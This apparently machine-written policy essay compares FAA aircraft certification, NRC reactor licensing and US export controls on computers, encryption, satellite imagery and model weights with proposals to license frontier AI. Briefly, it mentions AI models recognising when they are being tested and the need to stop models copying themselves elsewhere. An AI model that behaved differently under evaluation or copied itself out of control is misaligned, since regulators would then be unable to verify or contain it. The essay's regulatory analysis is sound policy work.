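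In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) goes further and blames "regulatory capture," meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. A Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but the Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not report this to the agency. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the nonpartisan inspector general also found that Boeing's structure did not give these employees enough independence.

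The inspector general also found, more troublingly, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process dealt poorly with new technology in an old model, so an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be dangerous. That suggests delegation was only part of the problem, since an FAA engineer who accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots would probably have approved the same sensor.

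### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The agency must also review assumptions about human behavior before it delegates findings on critical design features.

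The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA's *Notice 8110.119* describes milestones at which the agency must check whether a change during certification has made a system novel or unusual. These checks directly address the MCAS failure, because the software became much more powerful after its initial assessment.

The problems with the FAA's certification process have not all been fixed. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still lists two as open, including one on the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft. The FAA has also begun to return some delegated work to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness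 certificates for the MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 let it resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks.

### Salvador's scheme for frontier models

Salvador adapts the FAA's process to AI under a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. A developer would need approval to move from each phase to the next. The scheme covers any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold. No known model had reached that level when he wrote in 2024, although by outside estimates some have since.

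| Phase | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computing it plans to use | Decides whether the scheme applies |
| Before training | The model's design, a timetable, predicted capabilities, safety measures and site security | Grants or refuses permission to train |
| Training | Test results from saved versions of the model, and a plan for the final tests | Monitors the run, can pause it, and settles the certification basis |
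| Compliance | Evidence that the model meets each requirement | Repeats some of the tests, then authorizes or refuses deployment |
| After deployment | Further evaluations and incident reports | Inspects, and can suspend or revoke the certificate |

Before training, the developer must estimate how well the model will perform at several points during the run, with a margin of error. The regulator can order a pause if a model that is a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world and the developer expects it to improve substantially. Salvador argues that this gives developers a reason to predict accurately, because they pay for unnecessary security if they overestimate and risk an interruption if they underestimate.

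He defends the choice of the FAA as a model by pointing to its safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure is out of date, because a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. It was also a poor measure of certification when he used it. The FAA had certified the MAX, but the figure leaves out all 346 people killed in the MAX crashes because they were flying on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

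Salvador mentions the MAX mainly as an example of a company misleading its regulator, but it is also a useful test of his own scheme, which would have handled some of the failures well. Comparing predictions with results during training is similar to the milestones that Congress added in 2020, and would flag a system that had become more powerful than its developer first reported. The regulator would also have full access to the trained model, repeat a sample of the developer's tests without announcing which ones, and build a private collection of its own tests. If the FAA had repeated the simulator test with pilots who had never heard of MCAS, it might have found the bad assumption before the aircraft entered service.

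Salvador's scheme is weaker on modified versions of existing models. He expects most projects to have an oversight board of officials and independent experts, but he suggests that small changes to existing models might not need one. Developers build many of their products by modifying a model they already have, and calling a change small is itself a judgment about risk. That judgment can be wrong, as it was with MCAS, which looked like a small addition to an old aircraft.

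Salvador also suggests that a regulator short of staff could have more trusted developers supply automated evaluations. The FAA made a similar arrangement with Boeing for a similar reason. An AI regulator would be more tempted to delegate, because developers employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. If it delegated tests, it would need at least the protections that Congress added in 2020, and it should probably not delegate any test that depends on how people will react to the model.

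Salvador wants every requirement in the certification basis to be specific and testable, and the whole list to be comprehensive enough that a model which satisfies it is safe to deploy. He counts writing such a list, and showing that a model satisfies it, among the hardest problems he identifies. The MAX supports his worry. The regulator had decades of experience, and engineers understood the aircraft far better than they understand language models, but the list was still incomplete.

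Deliberate cheating would be even harder to catch. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and the deception ended in 2015 after an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told regulators. An AI developer could have one model certified and deploy another, or secretly use an unapproved model inside the company. Salvador recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and hopes that developers, like drug companies, will mostly comply because they want future approvals. He suggests that Boeing had less to lose because its success depends less on constant approval of new designs. But a developer that expected one model to put it permanently ahead of its competitors would care much less about the next approval.

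### Permits to build and licenses to operate

The NRC's traditional process for licensing reactors has two stages. A utility first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. When the plant is nearly finished, the utility applies for an operating license based on the final design. It cannot load fuel until the NRC grants that license.

This timing would suit AI because it requires permission before the hazard begins, and the hazard may begin well before the first sale. A reactor is dangerous once its operators start it, whether or not anyone buys the electricity. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outside regulators cannot see them. A license that applied only at public release would miss this period. Under a license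 modeled on the nuclear one, a developer would need permission before its own staff could put a new model to work.

A drawback of the two-stage process is that a utility can spend billions on a plant and then be unable to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the owner agreed to close the plant even though the NRC eventually granted it a full license in 1989.

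That year the NRC introduced an alternative. A reactor vendor can now get a *design certification*, which settles most safety questions about a standard design once. A utility can then apply for a *combined license*, which allows it to build a plant and later operate it. Before the utility loads fuel, the NRC must confirm that the finished plant has passed the inspections and tests listed in the license.

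The NRC also licenses nuclear material separately from reactors. Anyone who wants to possess plutonium or enriched uranium needs a license, even if they don't plan to build a reactor. Other licenses cover natural uranium and the radioactive sources that hospitals use. ControlAI's proposed compute license would similarly regulate whoever holds the hardware.

### What delayed Vogtle and NuScale

Georgia Power and its partners used the combined license for Vogtle 3 and 4, a pair of Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. They applied in March 2008, and the NRC granted the licenses in February 2012. The owners expected the reactors to cost about $14 billion and to start in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion in total.

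Most of the delay came after the NRC had approved the project. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, American contractors had little recent experience building reactors, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. China's first AP1000, under a different regulator, was also years late. But the NRC also contributed to the delay. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts required changes to new designs, and in 2012 inspectors found that steel in Unit 3's foundation differed from the certified design. The owners needed a license amendment before they could pour the concrete.

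NuScale had the opposite problem with its small reactor. It spent years getting approval and then lost its customer. NuScale applied for design certification at the end of 2016, and the NRC issued the final rule in January 2023. The company put its costs at more than $500 million. By the time the rule was issued, a group of Utah utilities was planning to buy a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. The group canceled its project in November 2023, after the expected price of electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The NRC approved the more powerful version in May 2025.

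Salvador accepts that approval regulation held back nuclear energy, but notes that its share of the blame is unclear, because American electricity generation also stagnated. A 2020 engineering study in *Joule* by Eash-Gates and colleagues supports a mixed explanation. It attributed more than half of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labor. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. It is hard for such studies to separate the effects of regulation from those of indirect expenses, because strict quality rules are one reason supervision costs so much.

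The more useful lesson for AI is that certifying a design is worth the expense if the owner then builds many identical plants. American utilities completed only two AP1000s. Frontier developers replace their designs every few months, so they would repeatedly face the expense and delay of a first approval. But millions of people could use an approved model as soon as it was ready, a benefit that a reactor vendor cannot get from certifying a design.

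The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues also suggest that similar caps could persuade AI developers to accept federal certification. This might work as an incentive, but capping developers' losses would give them less financial reason to be careful, so the certifying agency would have to catch more of the dangers itself.

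### The push to license reactors faster

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. The law reduced licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that licensing does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. The final rules are due in November 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect on safety.

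The NRC already appears to be working faster. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety evaluation for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. This suggests that some of the earlier delay was avoidable, although one application is weak evidence.

The reforms have also raised doubts about the agency's independence, especially after Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A licensing agency, whether for reactors or AI models, is useful only if it can refuse a license, and refusing becomes harder when the president can remove the people who decide.

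### What certification depends on

Both the FAA and the NRC rely on accepted engineering standards. Kierans and colleagues describe one aviation software standard, DO-178C, as requiring records that can be traced through the whole life of a program. An engineer can follow a requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. These records show where each function came from, but as MCAS demonstrates, they don't show that the requirement is safe.

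Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behavior comes from training and no particular line of code corresponds to a refusal. The problem is also unsolved in aviation. The FAA (2024) said in a presentation that existing software standards suit traditional programs but do not sufficiently cover AI that learns or behaves unpredictably. It has a roadmap for developing methods to assure the safety of AI in aircraft. If the agency Salvador wants to copy still lacks a standard for AI in a cockpit, a standard for general-purpose models is probably further away.

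Frontier models also lack measurable failure rates. Salvador cites the FAA's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per commercial space launch. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he doubts that anyone can yet calculate such a number for a frontier model, and suggests regulators might instead require developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

Besides the shortage of data, an AI system's safeguards may not fail independently, as the calculation with two sensors requires. A developer might place a filter behind a model so that a dangerous answer has to get past both. But if the developer trained the filter on data similar to the model's, the same trick may defeat both, and multiplying their failure rates would then give a figure that is far too low. Users also search for inputs that make a model fail and share the ones they find, a problem aircraft sensors don't have.

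Accident investigation is easier to copy. Congress created the FAA after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and crashes have led to new aviation rules ever since. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA, using wreckage and flight recorders. Salvador proposes a reporting system for AI incidents and near misses, and volunteers already maintain a public database of incidents. The United States has no standing investigator of AI accidents with comparable powers, but Congress could create one without waiting for better science. Developers could keep detailed records of what their models did, as airlines do with flight recorders.

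Investigations help only when a regulator acts on them. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within five months. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a related failure in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance allowed officials and operators to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge."

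AI most resembles aircraft and reactors in that its largest training runs happen at only a few sites. Inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or a reactor, and a data center with tens of thousands of chips is also hard to hide. Salvador therefore considers secret training a relatively minor problem. He relied partly on a 2023 executive order that required owners of large computing clusters to report them, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new law could restore the reporting requirement. The number of sites grows quickly after training, because a finished model needs much less hardware to run.

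Mark and Scher also draw on reactor safety features to suggest that frontier developers should keep some systems disconnected from outside networks and prevent models from copying themselves elsewhere. Isolation is more realistic during training and testing than in ordinary use. A reactor can stay sealed while it delivers electricity, but a commercial model has to exchange text with customers and increasingly needs access to their software.

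### Are chips like fissile material?

Nuclear controls depend on the difficulty of making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, since a country or group that knows how a bomb works still needs one of them to build it. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to these materials and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. On this view, governments could control AI largely by controlling who gets the chips.

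Several facts support the comparison. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and a single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and sellers can refuse to supply them. Cloud providers could verify their customers, and Salvador also points to proposals for on-chip mechanisms that would report how people use the chips. These controls would affect even developers who never applied for a license.

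Chips have one advantage over plutonium, which remains usable in weapons for many decades. Advanced chips fall behind within several years, so if a country lost access to new ones, its stockpile would lose much of its value.

One objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that few people have a legitimate reason to own plutonium, while advanced chips are also used to forecast the weather, design drugs and run online services. Another is that inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that nuclear weapons involve centralized control and clear physical constraints that AI lacks, so they limit their comparison to civilian reactors.

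The strongest objection is that the required quantity keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better designs can reduce that amount only so far. Salvador cites estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If both trends continued, a capability that costs *C* to train today would cost, after *t* years,

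*C* × 2^(−1.5*t*) × 2^(−0.5*t*) = *C* × 4^(−*t*)

The cost would fall by three quarters each year, so a model that cost $150 million to train would cost about $590,000 four years later. Salvador cites a similar projection, in which the cost of reaching the capabilities implied by his threshold falls from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. He concludes that the regulator would face pressure both to lower the threshold, so that dangerous models stay within the scheme, and to raise it, so that the scheme doesn't regulate anyone with a few chips.

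The value of chip controls therefore depends on which danger they are meant to prevent. If the danger is that a rival builds the most capable model first, controls could work for a long time, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. If the danger is a model with a fixed capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, controls can only delay the point at which many people can afford to train one. A government could use the delay to prepare defenses, for example by tightening controls on laboratory suppliers. But a thief who copies a trained model's weights doesn't have to pay for training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

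## Export licenses and technical thresholds: computers, encryption, satellite images and model weights

The United States already licenses one ingredient of frontier AI. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required companies to get an export license before selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Most proposals for frontier AI rely on a *technical threshold*, a measurable quantity above which a rule applies, such as Salvador's 10^26 operations. Export licensing has the longest record of using such thresholds. Officials used them to control supercomputers and encryption, and a separate licensing system used them for satellite images.

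### What counts as an export

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI. Many entries define an item by its performance. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that face extra license requirements, and has used it against Chinese chip firms with military ties.

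If an engineer in California shares controlled technical knowledge with a foreign colleague, US law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, called a *deemed export*. The rule covers people on work visas but not permanent residents. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so if BIS put an unpublished training method on the list, a company might need a license before some of its staff could read the code.

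BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which warns that a particular export could end up in a prohibited use. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that new regulations usually need. Nvidia received such a letter on August 26, 2022, about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. (In June 2026 officials singled out an AI developer, with an order against Anthropic's models.)

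A general rule on chips followed in October 2022, limiting both their computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data rate of its two leading chips and sold the modified versions in China. BIS took a year to ban those as well. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

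US export controls mostly exclude published information. BIS generally cannot require a license for software or data that anyone may obtain and pass on, including open-source software. A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Some countries are stricter. Dutch officials, for example, once required an export license for a virology paper.

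Export controls don't cover information that a company chooses to make public. An AI developer could therefore need a license to send unpublished model weights to one customer in Beijing, but generally would not need one to publish the weights for the whole world.

### Supercomputers

In 1992 the Commerce Department began to define a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Anything faster needed an export license. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how this threshold changed. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and from that year the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

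| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Why officials chose or raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | First definition |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer machines with more uses |
| 1996 | 7,000 | A Stanford study had concluded that the government could not control slower machines |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid technical change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid technical change |
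| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left and favored ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached this speed |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had little choice but to raise it. By 2004 an ordinary desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 definition would have covered every new office PC.

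But some of the dangerous uses remained as dangerous as before. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer with 958 MTOPS. From 1994 a machine of that speed was below the limit, so the controls still restricted the world's fastest computers but no longer covered some that had already proved useful for designing weapons.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought officials had raised the limits without working out what they were giving up. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study had no real evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. GAO's own analysis suggested that those countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. After the 1996 increase, computer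 export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over much of the work of checking their customers.

Congress responded in its defense authorization act for 1998 by requiring the president to report on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A new threshold for notifying the government of sales could take effect only six months after the report, a long delay in a fast-moving market, and Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. GAO still found fault with the reports. *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the rise to 190,000 MTOPS partly because countries of concern had struggled to build machines in the newly permitted range on their own. In 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with a new performance measure, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance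 Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his report again failed to address all three requirements.

The other problem was that buyers could avoid the limit by connecting many smaller computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cited clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS using readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the export control system ineffective for this reason. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, so they were not a perfect substitute. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

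Some buyers broke the rules. After the United States refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town. American officials were supposed to visit computers after delivery, but by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections in China. A visit could confirm where a computer was, but not what its owner was using it for.

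A threshold for AI training avoids the clustering problem in principle, because it counts all the operations in a training run, however many machines perform them. But as with the F-22, if officials keep raising the threshold to follow the best models, the rule stops covering models that were once considered dangerous enough to license. GAO's criticism suggests that officials needed to decide which uses to prevent and how much computing each one required. Desktop computers would still have gotten faster, but officials would have known when the control no longer served its purpose.

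### Encryption

Key length is a natural threshold for regulating encryption, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. During the Cold War the US government classed encryption as a munition, and in 1992 it agreed to let software companies export certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits after a quick review. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was too many for an ordinary person to search but not for an intelligence agency.

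Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days, mostly using idle workstations. At the end of 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products that would let officials recover the keys.

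Searching for a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as much work as searching for a 40-bit one, but 56-bit keys were still too weak. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review. By then foreign companies also sold strong encryption, online shops depended on it, and the government was fighting lawsuits that challenged its control of encryption code as a limit on speech.

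Web servers and browsers went on supporting weak "export-grade" encryption long after the rule ended so that they could communicate with old software, and most people forgot it was there. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who intercepted a connection could make the two ends use an export-grade key short enough to break. Logjam initially threatened an estimated 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites. A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016 and used 40-bit export ciphers in an obsolete protocol to read connections that used modern encryption. It put an estimated third of all servers offering encrypted web pages at risk. Many of the vulnerable sites served Americans, whom the rule was supposed to protect.

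It is hard to judge whether the limits were worthwhile, because the government has not published how much intelligence they yielded in the 1990s. They also weakened security in ways that nobody measured at the time. In AI, the closest comparison is to models that find flaws in software. A rule that kept such a model from foreign users would also stop foreign programmers from using it to repair their own code, some of which runs on American computers.

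### Satellite images

Since 1992 private companies have needed a US government license to operate an imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues these licenses, and for years it used them to limit resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The first companies could sell images at about one meter, and later licenses allowed half a meter. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take images at 41 centimeters, but its owner had to lower their resolution to 50 centimeters for ordinary customers. In 2014, as foreign competitors improved, the government allowed sales at 40 centimeters, and then at 25 centimeters once a newer satellite had operated for six months.

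Under a special rule that Congress passed in 1996, American companies could not sell images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign commercial sources. The limit should have loosened as foreign images improved, but NOAA kept it at two meters until 2020, although foreign companies had been selling much sharper images for years. NOAA then changed it to 40 centimeters.

In 2020 NOAA adopted a similar idea for the whole industry. It abandoned general resolution limits and now places each satellite system in one of three tiers:

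- *Tier 1* covers systems whose images are substantially the same as those already available from sources outside NOAA's licensing, mainly foreign companies. They face few conditions beyond those in the statute.
- *Tier 2* covers systems whose images are available only from other American licensees. The government can order these companies to limit their operations temporarily, for example during a war.
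- *Tier 3* covers systems with capabilities that nobody else sells. NOAA can add special conditions, but they normally expire after a year, and the government can extend them only to a total of three years.

A satellite system moves to a lower tier when competitors catch up. Because of the time limit, officials must justify keeping a restriction, whereas the supercomputer controls stayed in place until the president justified relaxing them. In August 2023 NOAA announced that it had removed 39 conditions from Tier 3 licenses.

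Relaxing controls on products that foreign competitors also offer suits harms that depend on who has an advantage. If an enemy can buy the same satellite image from a French company, stopping an American company from selling it protects nobody. The approach suits other harms less well, because a model that helps amateurs make pathogens is still dangerous after a foreign competitor releases a similar one. A government might still conclude that controlling its own developers had become pointless, but the control would then have failed, and the government would need another defense. The approach also lets the least careful country set the standard for everyone else.

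### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip controls to most of the world. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

The new control list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company would need a license to send them to many countries. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception to deploy controlled weights abroad, except in countries under an arms embargo. The rule also applied to some weights that foreign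 developers produced on chips made with American technology.

Models with openly available weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training had exceeded 10^26 operations. This resembles the satellite rule, because the control would have relaxed as freely available models improved. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, also states that the security guidelines for data centers do not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. A developer could therefore have escaped the license requirement by publishing its model's weights, even though this would have made them available to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from. This gap matters mainly for developers that already favor open release, since few companies would give up a product worth billions of dollars to avoid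 applying for a license.

The rule treated selling access as much less risky than moving the weights. Approved data centers abroad could offer customers access to a controlled model through an interface, and could fine-tune the model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. They had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices and cap the rate at which data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, only a narrow, carefully reviewed connection was allowed. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold works out to about 63 kilobytes per second, which is more than enough for a person reading text.

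These are some of the most detailed security rules that any government has written for model weights, but nobody had to follow them. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rules. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the framework would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officials not to enforce the framework and promised a replacement.

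BIS needs to publish a new regulation to repeal the old one, and a year after the announcement it had not done so. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework was still legally in effect, although BIS was treating it as repealed. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the framework was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier likewise reported in *BIS Export Controls* (2026), around the middle of 2026, that no formal repeal had taken place. The episode doesn't show whether controls on weights would work, but it does show that a control offers little protection when one administration can write it without Congress and the next can use a press release to announce that it will ignore it.

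### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

Suppose the framework had stayed in force, and that in 2025 a developer needed exactly 10^26 operations to train a model with some dangerous capability. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years the same capability requires

10^26 / *f*^*t*

If *f* is 3, the requirement after two years is 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is well below the framework's threshold and slightly above ControlAI's. If *f* is 6, the requirement is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both.

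The best-known estimate of *f* comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which compared models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated the eight-month halving time that Salvador cites, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study from the same research group, combined results from many tests and found higher but broadly consistent rates. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable central guess, and sixfold is possible.

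Comparing two models gives a similar rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released 21 months later, performed at least as well on most tests. Its developer reported that it has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A standard approximation multiplies these two figures together and then by six, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The computation used therefore fell about sixfold in 21 months, or a little under threefold a year. The true rate was probably higher because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, but two models are a small sample.

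The rate of algorithmic progress may also be lower for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements from 2012 to 2023. Those that help at any scale accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over the period, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. Others had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for all algorithms. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the transformer, a model design whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing.

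| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 11.4 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |

At the lowest of these rates, a legislature could review the threshold every few years, but at the highest, the threshold could be out of date before an agency had finished writing the rule. The rates could also change, and historical data are of little help in predicting what happens as AI systems take over more of the research.

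A count of training operations also leaves out improvements that developers make after training. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, found that many techniques, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, improved results on relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training would, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities, but its own training may use far fewer operations than the threshold.

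The obvious response is to lower the threshold each year. With a threefold reduction each year, a regulator that started at 10^26 would need a threshold of about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years to keep covering the same capability. Salvador's worry about regulating anyone with a few chips would then apply. The supercomputer officials faced the same choice and raised their limit.

### Other ways to trigger a license

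Some proposals set a spending threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have exempted small developers, and more of them each year. But a spending threshold is a worse measure of a fixed capability than a threshold on operations, because reaching that capability takes fewer operations over time and each operation also costs less.

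Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, suggested basing regulation on the company rather than the model, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year of spending on AI research. This would help because a company that spends that much probably has several risky projects, including models it uses only internally, and it couldn't escape regulation by keeping each training run slightly below a limit.

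Revenue is even easier to check. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test exempts universities and small start-ups, but it can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The AI company Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without having a product.

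Both company-based tests work only if dangerous capabilities stay with rich companies. A rich company will probably be the first to develop a given capability, but the cost of matching it falls each year afterwards, so it becomes less likely that only rich companies have it.

Only a test of capability addresses the harm directly. A regulator could require a license for any model that gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen, however much computing power its developer used. Better algorithms would not make such a threshold obsolete. But the regulator would need reliable tests, which are hard to design because models can recognize when they are being tested. The rule also could not apply before training, because there would be no model to test. And a regulator cannot test every model to find out which ones need a license.

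An easily measured quantity, such as computing or spending, is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models than for defining which models are dangerous. The test results could then determine which models need a license. The computing threshold could be fairly low, since a company that exceeded it would face the cost of testing rather than a possible ban. Developers below it could still produce a dangerous model, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests when it had evidence about a particular model, much as BIS can send a letter to a single exporter.

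## Nuclear knowledge that is secret from birth

Export controls do not cover published research, but American nuclear law can forbid publication, even by a private citizen who has never worked for the government. Physicists began keeping nuclear results secret before Congress passed that law, and supporters of classifying AI research cite their example.

### Physicists censor themselves

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was by then in New York, immediately saw that this might lead to a bomb. If each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction. On February 2, 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research in Paris, and suggested not publishing such results.

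Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes how this first attempt failed. Szilard proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

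In April, Joliot refused to keep his results secret. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also expected somebody else to publish first, in which case his team would lose the credit and perhaps its funding. A news report had wrongly said that an American group already had his result. Fermi had written to him without mentioning secrecy, so as far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. On April 22 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

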